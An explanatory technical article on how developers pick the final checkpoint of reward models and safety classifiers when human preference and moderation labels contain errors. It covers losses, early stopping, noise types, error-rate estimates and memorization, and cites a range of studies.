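# Choosing the final checkpoint of reward models and safety classifiers trained on noisy human labels

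## What a checkpoint is and why the choice matters

Developers of large language models rely on reward models and safety classifiers, two kinds of auxiliary model that learn from human judgments. A reward model learns from human comparisons of responses to give each response a score, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. A safety classifier learns to flag harmful prompts or responses so that a chatbot's operator can block them. Training adjusts either model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The training software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and when training ends the team must choose which checkpoint to keep.

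The final checkpoint, saved at the end of the planned training run, is the obvious choice and often a good one. But some human labels are wrong, and a model that trains on them for long enough can get worse at the task while it gets better at reproducing the labels. Held-out labels may not reveal the decline, because they usually come from the same people, who make the same sorts of mistakes.

### What the two models learn from

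A training item for a reward model is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person preferred. In an example from NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's open training library, the user asks for the capital of Germany. The preferred response names Berlin and the rejected one names Munich. The reward model scores the conversation once with each response, giving r_chosen and r_rejected. The difference between these scores is the reward margin.

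To turn a margin into something trainable, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a guide to training on human feedback, derives the loss. Give each item i a hidden strength p_i, and let the chance that a judge prefers i to j be p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by the first term, and the chance becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over the dataset,

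loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With natural logarithms, a margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a margin of 2 gives 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

Now suppose the annotator clicks on the wrong response and records Munich as the preferred one. The loss depends only on the recorded label, not on which answer is true. A model that scores Berlin four points above Munich therefore has a loss of 4.02 on this item, and the next update moves its scores toward Munich. The strength of this push is 1 − σ(margin), so a wrong label pushes hardest when the model is confidently right. Here the push is 0.98, compared with 0.02 if the label had been right.

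A training item for a safety classifier is simpler, for instance the prompt "How do I read my ex's email without her noticing?" with the label "unsafe". Code the label as y = 1 for unsafe and y = 0 for safe, and let p be the model's probability of "unsafe". The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −(y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p))

If a classifier gives a prompt a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, the binary cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when the label is "unsafe" and 2.30 when an annotator has marked the prompt "safe". *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses this loss to train classifiers on top of two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. Other classifiers write their verdict as text. CompanionGuard, described in *CompanionSafe* (2026), outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe items, one of 13 categories. Its training adjusts the probability of the words in the verdict. The Bradley-Terry loss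 used for reward models is also binary cross-entropy, applied to the margin between two responses' scores with the recorded choice always coded as 1, so wrong labels affect reward models and safety classifiers in much the same way.

### Steps, splits and stopping

The software divides the training items into batches. For each batch it computes the average loss and adjusts the weights once, which is one step. A full pass through the training items is an epoch. CompanionGuard's training set has 16,846 items and its batches hold 32, so its single epoch takes about 527 steps, or half an hour on eight GPUs.

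Storage limits how many checkpoints a team can keep. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 72 billion weights takes 144 gigabytes. Training libraries therefore delete checkpoints during training. According to NVIDIA's reference page *nemo_rl.utils.checkpoint*, a user can name a metric and a number k, and the software keeps the k best checkpoints by that metric, with ties going to the more recent one. If the user names no metric, it keeps the k most recent. This setting deserves more thought than it probably gets, because if a team later comes to distrust its metric, the software may have already deleted the checkpoint the team wants.

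Checkpoints need to be ranked on data that wasn't used to adjust the weights, so teams split their labeled items into a training set, a validation set for choosing among checkpoints and a test set for measuring the chosen one. OpenAI split the prompts for its 2022 InstructGPT models by user, so that no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set. A random split would have put near-duplicates in both the training set and the other two sets, and rewarded the model for recalling them.

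Validation data can also differ in kind from the training data. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier OpenAI summarization project. The paired summaries came from 47 pairings of source models in the project's training set and 241 in its validation set. The researchers attribute their reward models' lower accuracy on the validation set to this difference, so a gap between training and validation accuracy does not prove overfitting.

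A separate test set is needed because choosing the checkpoint with the best score favors checkpoints that scored well by luck. *path_boost* (2026), which documents a Python package for a different kind of predictive model, states that the score on the set used to decide when to stop training is optimistic, and that the reported result must come from data used for neither training nor stopping. Breaking this rule sometimes does little damage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) checks whether choosing a safety classifier's checkpoint on the test set had inflated its results. It uses F1, which combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful. Across six tasks, the checkpoint with the best test F1 beat the one with the best validation F1 by at most 0.019, and by less than 0.008 on five of them. The paper still kept a checkpoint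 from the end of the third epoch as a compromise, because later ones detected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better but had forgotten more of the earlier training.

Early stopping both chooses a checkpoint and decides when to end training. The user picks a selection signal, which is the quantity used to rank checkpoints, and a number of epochs called the patience. After each epoch, the software computes the signal on the validation set and saves the checkpoint if the value is the best so far. If that many epochs pass in a row without a new best, training ends and the software returns the saved checkpoint, which is by then as many epochs old as the patience.

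*Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024) gives an example in which training with a patience of 20 epochs stops at epoch 70 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, the same run continues to epoch 140 and returns epoch 100, which has a lower validation loss. The shorter patience ended training during a temporary plateau. A variant uses a moving average of the validation loss to decide when to stop, then returns the epoch with the lowest unsmoothed loss. *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that if the patience equals the total number of planned epochs, early stopping never triggers, and the checkpoint is chosen from the whole run after it ends. This takes more computing time but avoids stopping too soon. Patience helps when the validation curve fluctuates, but it can't correct for a curve that measures the wrong quantity.

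### Three curves

Three quantities can diverge during training. Training loss measures the model's fit to the recorded labels of the training items. Noisy accuracy is the share of held-out items on which the model matches the recorded human label, even if that label is wrong. Target accuracy is the share of held-out items on which the model gives the correct answer. The team cares about target accuracy but can't compute it without carefully checked labels.

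The table shows an invented reward model with five checkpoints and 1,000 held-out comparisons. Annotators labeled 800 of them correctly and 200 incorrectly. The table has a column for validation loss, the average loss on these comparisons, because many teams use it to choose a checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Training loss | Validation loss | Right labels matched (of 800) | Wrong labels matched (of 200) | Noisy accuracy | Target accuracy |
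|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 624 | 60 | 68.4% | 76.4% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 672 | 70 | 74.2% | **80.2%** |
| 3 | 0.43 | **0.53** | 680 | 100 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 672 | 120 | **79.2%** | 75.2% |
| 5 | **0.18** | 0.66 | 640 | 130 | 77.0% | 71.0% |

Training loss is lowest at checkpoint 5, noisy accuracy is highest at checkpoint 4, and validation loss is lowest at checkpoint 3. Early stopping on validation loss with a patience of one would also return checkpoint 3. The best model is checkpoint 2. Compared with checkpoint 2, target accuracy is 2.2 points lower when selecting by validation loss, 5.0 points lower when selecting by noisy accuracy, and 9.2 points lower when keeping the final checkpoint.

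Checkpoints 2 and 4 both match 672 of the correct labels. Checkpoint 4 has higher noisy accuracy only because it matches 120 of the wrong labels, while checkpoint 2 matches 70. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so whenever the model matches a wrong label, it gets the comparison wrong. The model never trained on these items, so it can't have memorized their labels. It must have picked up some habit of the annotators, such as a preference for longer answers. If the errors had been random, noisy and target accuracy would have tended to rise and fall together.

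Both columns of matched labels are invisible in practice. A team sees 74.2% become 79.2% and concludes that training is going well.

### How teams have chosen

Early developers of reward models saw overfitting as the main danger and mostly dealt with it by limiting training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They averaged the outputs of several predictors, holding out 1/e of the data (about 37%) as a validation set for each. They then tuned a penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss 10% to 50% above the training loss. New comparisons kept arriving during training, so there was no finished series of checkpoints to pick from, and they used the validation loss to set the penalty instead.

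Christiano and colleagues also built human error into the loss. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability of a choice becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(margin). That probability can't fall below 5%, so the loss on any one comparison stays below about 3.0 however wrong the label is, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry loss has no upper limit.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT. Nine responses yield 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch (one pass through the data) because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. The team then put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch and processed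 each response once, which improved both accuracy and loss on the validation set. They still trained for only one epoch. Changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) by up to half made little difference, but more epochs made the validation loss clearly worse.

In the same project, OpenAI also trained models to imitate responses that labelers had written. Validation loss got worse after one epoch, but training for up to 16 epochs kept improving both reward-model scores and human ratings. OpenAI chose among these models by reward-model score. Choosing the lowest validation loss would have given them a model that people rated lower. The result doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because these models generated text.

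Meta also trained the two reward models for its *Llama 2* (2023) chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, for one epoch, after finding in earlier experiments that longer training could overfit. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of new annotations as a test set. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes reward models trained for 30 to 50 epochs. For two of them, the team kept the version with the best pairwise accuracy on its development (validation) set. One of those two had just 6,821 training pairs. Thirty epochs on those pairs would come to about 205,000 comparisons, far fewer than one epoch on the 1.4 million that Meta had collected. The amount of training in one epoch therefore varies widely between projects.

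Lambert calls training for one epoch the most common practice and says it is done to avoid overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters, uses the Bradley-Terry loss with batches of 256, and stops after one epoch because longer schedules gave worse results. A good reason to stop there is that every batch is new to the model during the first epoch, so the loss computed just before each update measures performance on unseen data nearly as well as a validation loss does. In later epochs, the model has already trained on those examples, so the training loss is no longer a reliable substitute. Stopping after one epoch only protects against overfitting from repetition, and the model can still learn a labeling habit that recurs across thousands of examples.

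More recent evidence weakens the rule. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, the team trained many reward models, varying the learning rate, base model, dataset and number of epochs. Of the 18 best models it lists, eight had trained for two epochs, and longer training did not inherently hurt results when the team used the reward models to train other models. The count doesn't show how much a second epoch helps, because it doesn't compare one-epoch and two-epoch versions of the same model. But the results are enough to show that the warnings from 2022 and 2023 were about particular datasets and models, and that a team with the computing budget should save a checkpoint after each epoch and compare them.

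The basis for comparing checkpoints is less settled. NVIDIA gives a validation loss as an example metric for ranking reward-model checkpoints. Recipes for safety classifiers vary more. CompanionGuard uses a fixed epoch, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* trains BERT for two epochs and GPT-2 for one. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains for up to three epochs and keeps the checkpoint with the best F1 on the official validation set of AEGIS2.0, a public safety dataset. *ExpGuard* (2026) plans three epochs and stops at the end of the second. Checkpoints trained for the same number of epochs need not be equivalent, because the learning rate can depend on the planned length of the run. ExpGuard's learning rate follows a cosine curve over the planned three epochs. If the curve runs down to zero, the rate is still about a quarter of its peak after two epochs. In a run planned for two epochs, it would have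 reached zero by then, and the weights would have had time to settle.

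## Kinds of label error and how common they are

Both the number of wrong labels and which examples have them affect the choice of checkpoint. The errors in the invented table above were misleading because they followed a pattern. Researchers therefore classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on.

### Five terms

Under symmetric noise, every item is equally likely to be mislabeled, and if there are several wrong labels, each is equally likely. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) simulates this on preference data by swapping the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability. Misclicks by real annotators come close to symmetric noise, because an annotator is about as likely to misclick when only one response correctly names Germany's capital as when the responses are two almost identical poems. Similarly, a moderator who misclicks would mislabel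 a request for bomb-making instructions about as often as a borderline joke.

Class-conditional noise has a separate error rate for each correct label. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls it asymmetric noise. For example, moderators who don't want to annoy users might pass 20% of unsafe prompts and block only 5% of safe ones. Preference pairs have no natural classes because the order of the responses is arbitrary, but the better response's position on the screen can serve as the class. An annotator who favors the left-hand response will mislabel more of the pairs whose better response is on the right.

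With instance-dependent noise, the probability ρ(x) that item x gets a wrong label varies from item to item. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect this, which is that annotators make more mistakes on hard, ambiguous or degraded items. Few annotators would get the capital of Germany wrong, but when comparing two medical answers, many would miss a wrong dosage in the fourth paragraph of the better-written one. A moderator who doesn't program might mark "How do I kill a child process?" unsafe.

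If ρ(x) exceeds one half for some kind of item, most labelers get that kind of item wrong, and the error is systematic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a likely case, in which crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. A similar case in moderation would be a request to buy a drug under a street name that most moderators don't know. Collecting more votes on such items makes the error more likely. If five people label an item independently and each has a 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the majority is wrong 16% of the time.

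Such cases cannot occur under class-preserving noise. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, define this as noise under which, for every item, the most likely recorded label is also the most likely correct label. In their example, some people label wolves as dogs, and the noise stops being class-preserving once a wolf is more likely to be labeled "dog" than "wolf". With c possible labels, symmetric noise is class-preserving as long as the error rate is below (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten labels and 50% for two. Preference pairs and safe/unsafe decisions have two possible labels, so their noise is class-preserving if ρ(x) is below one half on every item. A pair that 60% of annotators get right meets this condition, and so does a slang-filled prompt that 55% of moderators recognize as unsafe.

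The overall error rate doesn't determine whether noise is class-preserving. Suppose the correct label depends on a dead link in 5% of comparisons, annotators get 80% of those wrong, and they make no other mistakes. The noise is then not class-preserving, even though only 4% of all labels are wrong. Symmetric noise is class-preserving even at an error rate of 40%.

We can't tell which kind of noise produced an error from a single wrong label. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) reproduces an item labeled "harmless" that contains harmful content. It comes from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The label could be a misclick or a mistake that nearly everyone would make. To find out, several more people would have to label similar items.

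### Errors and disagreements

These definitions assume that each item has a correct label. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* makes the assumption explicit by giving one label a probability of 1 and all others 0. This is reasonable for a question about the capital of Germany, but much less so for a comparison in which a user wants help setting up a running routine and one response asks what kind of running interests them while the other asks what kind of program they want. An annotator has to pick one of the responses, and it would not be a mistake to pick either.

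Similar cases arise in moderation, such as a short story in which a character uses a slur, when the written policy doesn't cover fiction. Two moderators may apply the policy with equal care and reach different answers. Their disagreement can be useful information about the item, and treating one of the labels as noise would discard it. Bai and colleagues left more room for such disagreement than most projects do, because they let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It seems best to reserve "error" for labels that a careful check against an agreed standard would overturn.

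### What an agreement rate implies

Most datasets don't come with a list of their errors, so people often infer an error rate from how often two labelers agree. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each errs independently at rate e, the probability of agreement is

A = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for the smaller value of e gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

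Agreement of 63% then implies that each labeler errs about 24.5% of the time. If one of them is always right, every disagreement is the other's mistake, so the other's error rate is 37%. Shen and colleagues cite higher agreement for two OpenAI datasets. The 76% agreement on summaries implies an error rate of 14% under the first assumption or 24% under the second, and the 73% agreement on general instructions implies 16% or 27%.

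The 63% figure comes from Bai and colleagues, who measured agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of roughly 162,000 choices between two chatbot replies. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites the same paper for agreement of 60% to 70% among different crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues used about 320 test comparisons and suspected that these were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Even for a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error would be about five points, which gives the 24.5% estimate a range of 20% to 30%.

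Both readings of the 63% are uncertain, less because of sampling error than because nobody showed that the researchers were always right, or that they erred as often as the crowdworkers. Their errors may also not be independent. When a researcher and a crowdworker are both misled by the same dead link, they agree, so shared errors make the labels look more accurate than they are.

Estimates based on agreement also understate the error rate when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons are so easy that nobody gets them wrong. For overall agreement to be 63%, each labeler must get 36% of the rest wrong. The average error rate is then 29%, rather than the 24.5% it would be if all comparisons were equally hard.

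Comparisons in which neither response is better have the opposite effect. If 74% of the pairs were toss-ups that people answered at random, and everyone answered the other 26% correctly, agreement would again be 63%, with no errors. This extreme case is somewhat implausible, because Bai and colleagues had already dropped comparisons on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. But HH-RLHF seems to contain many close calls. Shen and colleagues measured how similar the two responses in each pair were and found many more near-matches in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written ratings.

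### Preference strength

An agreement rate can't identify which labels are wrong. To look for doubtful labels in HH-RLHF, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, January 2024). For each comparison, they averaged the ten reward margins and called the result its preference strength.

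Preference strength was below zero for about 25% of the training comparisons, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on labels favoring the chosen one. In one of these comparisons, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." and the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. The preference strength is −5.86, and the label seems clearly wrong. The pair about running routines has a preference strength of 0.0027.

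To check the measure, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, sorted the comparisons by preference strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched 16.4% of the human labels in the group with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. This is good evidence that preference strength reflects a real property of the labels, but weaker evidence that a quarter of them are wrong, because GPT-4 may share biases with the reward models, such as a bias toward longer answers.

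The team also sorted the data by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The sorting partly explains the worse-than-chance result. The bottom tenths contain the labels that go most strongly against the general pattern, so a model trained only on them will learn the reverse of that pattern. Labels from a minority of annotators with different values would also end up in those tenths.

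### The Cleanlab estimates

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent estimates for five datasets, made with the open-source package Cleanlab.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Items | Flagged | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
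| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The last column is the number of flagged items divided by the total, so it depends on how Cleanlab flags items. Cleanlab uses the method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The user first trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the probability of each label for the rest, and repeats this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. For each label, the software then averages the predicted probability of that label over all the items that carry it, and uses this average as the label's threshold. It flags an item if the predicted probability of some other label reaches that other label's threshold.

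Suppose a classifier gives prompts labeled "unsafe" an average probability of 0.8 of being unsafe. A prompt labeled "safe" is then flagged if its predicted probability of being unsafe is 0.85, but not if it is 0.7. A flag therefore means that the classifier confidently predicted a different label, but the classifier may be wrong.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how often that happens in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* by showing flagged items from ten well-known datasets to five workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it, which confirmed 51% of the flags on average. The share ranged from 15% for a set of handwritten digits to 90% for a set of audio clips, so no single discount fits all the figures in the table. Correctly labeled items were often flagged because they were unusual, such as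 a photograph of an airplane taken from inside the cockpit. The workers rejected the labels of 725 of the 1,310 flagged film reviews, but a majority agreed on a different label for only 173. They reached no majority on the other 552, which look more ambiguous than mislabeled.

There are further reasons to doubt the two highest estimates. With two labels, the method flags about half of the items if its classifier has learned nothing, even when every label is correct. SHP's 47.77% is close to that. Pan and colleagues don't name the classifier they used for these datasets, so a reader can't tell how good it was. They also score responses one at a time, and their 321,600 items for HH-RLHF are about twice the number of comparisons that Bai and colleagues describe. If each response became its own item, labeled by whether it had won, many labels would be nearly impossible to predict, because whether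 a mediocre response wins depends on its rival. In the three datasets with low estimates, each response is rated on a scale, which avoids this problem.

Low estimates can also mislead. If annotators make the same mistake consistently, a classifier learns to predict it and the software has nothing to flag. UltraFeedback's labels come from a single language model, so systematic errors could easily affect more than the estimated 6.09% of them. The method also assumes class-conditional noise, while Pan and colleagues argue convincingly that preference noise is instance-dependent. They still treat the three low-scoring datasets as close to error-free in their experiments. HH-RLHF's 38.97% is close to the 37% from the agreement calculation, but probably by coincidence. HH-RLHF's labels are noisier than most, and their true error rate could plausibly be 15% or 35%.

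### What wrong labels do to the training loss

Pan and colleagues also derive how errors enter the loss. For a given item x, the recorded label is right with probability 1 − ρ(x) and wrong with probability ρ(x). Averaging over both possibilities, and then over items, gives

expected loss = E[(1 − ρ(x)) · L_clean(x) + ρ(x) · L_noise(x)]

where L_clean is the model's loss against the correct label, L_noise is its expected loss against a wrong one, and E is the average over items. Training minimizes the sum, so it rewards the model for fitting wrong labels in proportion to how common they are.

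Minimizing the expected Bradley-Terry loss makes a reward model rank a preference pair backwards only when the label error rate ρ(x) is above 50%. Let m be the score of the truly better response minus the score of the other. The expected loss is −(1 − ρ) log σ(m) − ρ log σ(−m), which is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ρ, or m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). The best margin is 1.39 at an error rate of 20% and 0.41 at 40%, so the model still ranks the pair correctly, but with less confidence. At 60% the best margin is −0.41, and the model ranks the pair backwards. The formula therefore supports a narrower claim than Pan and colleagues' conclusion that a high ρ(x) inevitably leads to overfitting.

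Experiments roughly fit this picture. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, but the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. When many labels are averaged, then, only systematic errors reverse the ranking. A real training set usually has only one label for each pair, though, and a large enough model can fit that label even if it is wrong.

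## Memorizing individual wrong labels

To fit a single wrong label, a model usually has to memorize it, which means learning to reproduce the recorded label of one training item without learning anything that carries over to new items. Neural networks can do this on a large scale. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which an ordinary image network fitted its entire training set whatever share of the labels was wrong, and then did very badly on new images. But memorizing takes time, and the model at an early checkpoint may have learned the task before memorizing many errors.

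### Why shared patterns come first

Most training uses some form of gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of one true and one false answer, and pick the true answer 800 times. The reward margin in each comparison is the sum of a weight that rewards truth, shared by all comparisons, and a weight that belongs to that comparison alone, perhaps because of an odd phrase that occurs nowhere else. All weights start at zero, so under the Bradley-Terry loss every label at first pushes with a strength of 0.5. The 800 right labels and 200 wrong ones push the shared weight in opposite directions, for a net push of 300 toward truth. Each individual weight gets only the 0.5 from its own label, so the shared weight moves 600 times as fast.

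At a 20% error rate, the margin settles at about 1.39, which gives the true answer a probability of 0.8. Each right label then contributes a gradient of 0.2, and each wrong label contributes 0.8 in the opposite direction, so the 800 right labels and 200 wrong ones cancel out at 160 each. After that, only the weights specific to individual examples can lower the loss much further. The gradient on these weights is four times as large for a wrong label as for a right one, so the model memorizes the wrong labels faster.

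Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) proved a version of this in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping Is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They assume the inputs form tight, well-separated clusters and all items in a cluster have the same correct label. Someone may change a fixed fraction of the labels in each cluster, as long as the fraction is small compared with the gap between the label values. The network has one hidden layer, starts from random weights and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error. It must be wide, but the required width depends on the clusters, not on the number of training items.

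Under these assumptions, the network reaches a point early in training at which it gives the correct answer for every training item, including those with wrong labels. Its weights are still close to where they started. Fitting the wrong labels would require different answers to nearly identical inputs, so the weights would have to move much farther, which takes many more steps. The theorem guarantees that a good stopping point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it on real data. It also doesn't cover pretrained language models, which don't start from random weights, or clusters in which most labels are wrong.

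Experiments suggest that the kind of noise also affects how soon a network memorizes wrong labels. Song and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after changing 40% of the labels. The network memorized wrong labels sooner when the mislabeled images in a class all got the same wrong label than when they got random ones. This fits the arithmetic above, because errors of the same kind affect the same weights. A model may not need to memorize errors that most labelers share, and can learn them within one epoch.

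In the invented example, memorization doesn't harm accuracy on new comparisons because they don't contain the odd phrases. Real networks don't separate their features so neatly, and fitting one wrong label can shift the scores of other items. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, observed this with an image network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with 40% symmetric noise. Once the network began to fit many wrong labels, its test error rose. It also became erratic on the correctly labeled training images, and failed to classify more than half of them correctly for eight epochs in a row.

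### The loss floor

Training loss can reveal memorization when the noise rate is known. Suppose that every comparison has a clear-cut right answer and that symmetric noise flips 20% of the labels. Nothing in a fresh comparison indicates whether its label is one of the flipped ones, so a model can do no better than give the right answer a probability of 0.8. Its loss is then 0.22 on the right labels and 1.61 on the wrong ones, and the average is

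−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. More confidence makes the result worse. A model that gives every right answer a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.64 on the same labels. The floor is 0.33 nats with 10% flips, 0.61 with 30% and 0.67 with 40%.

Suppose that the training loss on 10,000 such comparisons is 0.30. Chance variation in the number of flipped labels would move the average by only about 0.01, so luck can't explain a loss this low. The model must have memorized which comparisons have flipped labels.

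The floor also applies to the training loss during the first epoch, when every batch is still new to the model. If the loss stays near 0.52 until the end of that epoch and drops to 0.40 on the first few batches of the next, the model has memorized labels from the first epoch. A low training loss doesn't prove that target accuracy has fallen, because some of the drop comes from memorizing correct labels, and the model may have fitted the wrong ones without much effect on anything else.

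With real annotators the calculation is less reliable, because the floor depends on how the errors are spread. If annotators label half of the comparisons correctly and mislabel 40% of the other half, the overall error rate is still 20%, but the floor falls to 0.34. If the errors are entirely predictable, it falls to zero. Comparisons in which neither response is better raise the average, since each has a floor of 0.69. A team that only has a rough error rate for its dataset therefore shouldn't treat 0.50 as a hard boundary. Comparing training loss with the loss on held-out items of the same kind is more practical, because a widening gap indicates memorization and the team doesn't need to estimate the noise rate.

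### When test error falls twice

In some training runs, test error falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. Early stopping can miss the second fall because it relies on the assumption that a model that starts getting worse will keep getting worse. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2021) documented the pattern in *Deep Double Descent*, training image networks for as many as 4,000 epochs. It was clearest with label noise and in networks well above the size needed to fit the whole training set. Networks that could only just fit the training set got worse and stayed worse, while smaller ones kept improving.

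One plausible explanation is that the network first learns the shared patterns, and test error falls. It then begins to fit wrong labels in ways that disturb its answers to similar items, and test error rises. A large enough network can eventually fit each wrong label as an isolated exception, which restores many of the other answers. Measurements by Yuan and colleagues are partly consistent with this. After test error started to rise, the network's predictions on its own training set changed more and more from epoch to epoch, then settled down. But in their run, test error levelled off at that stage instead of falling again.

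A patience rule works badly with double descent. Suppose that validation error falls to 22% at epoch 12, climbs to 30%, returns to 22% at epoch 90 and ends at 19% at epoch 200. With a patience of 20 epochs, training stops at epoch 32 and the software returns the checkpoint from epoch 12. The patience would have to be about 80 epochs to reach the better checkpoint, and nobody could predict the second descent from the curve up to epoch 32. The second minimum may also be higher than the first, in which case the extra training doesn't produce a better checkpoint.

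Double descent is probably a minor worry for reward models, because developers rarely train them for more than a few epochs and the second descent comes after the model has fitted most of its training labels. It matters more for small safety classifiers, which need little enough compute that developers can train them for a hundred epochs. A team training one can complete one long run, save checkpoints throughout and look at the whole validation curve before choosing a patience for early stopping.

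### Fine-tuned language models

Most of this evidence comes from image networks trained from random weights. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which already has features for grammar, topic and often truth. It may need only small changes to use them.

*Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2022) fine-tuned BERT to find names in text after corrupting some of the labels. BERT learned the general patterns in roughly the first epoch. Its scores on training and validation data then barely changed for some time. It started to memorize the wrong labels and do worse on the validation data only after this plateau, which was shorter when there was more noise. A checkpoint from anywhere on the plateau was nearly as good as one trained on clean labels, so the exact choice mattered little.

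The same study also found that BERT learned mostly from frequent patterns and did poorly on kinds of names that occurred only a few times. Early in training, a few correct labels for an unusual kind of item have little more influence than a few wrong ones. A team that stops training a safety classifier early to keep it from memorizing wrong labels may therefore end up with a classifier that misses the rare types of harm the team most wanted to catch.

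Newer experiments have injected errors into the training data of reward models much larger than BERT. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for five epochs on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated how strongly they preferred one response to another on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. The paper replaced some of these ratings with random ones. A random rating falls on the wrong side of zero three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the ratings reverses about 11% of the preferences. The paper tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two sets of response pairs with known better answers.

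| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% noise, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but lost 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at that level as matching the baseline. The loss might be chance, because RewardBench scores also varied in a companion experiment, from 80.8% to 84.6%, with no clear relation to the amount of noise. That experiment moved some ratings up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference. By 50% noise, the decline is too consistent across the two benchmarks to dismiss as chance.

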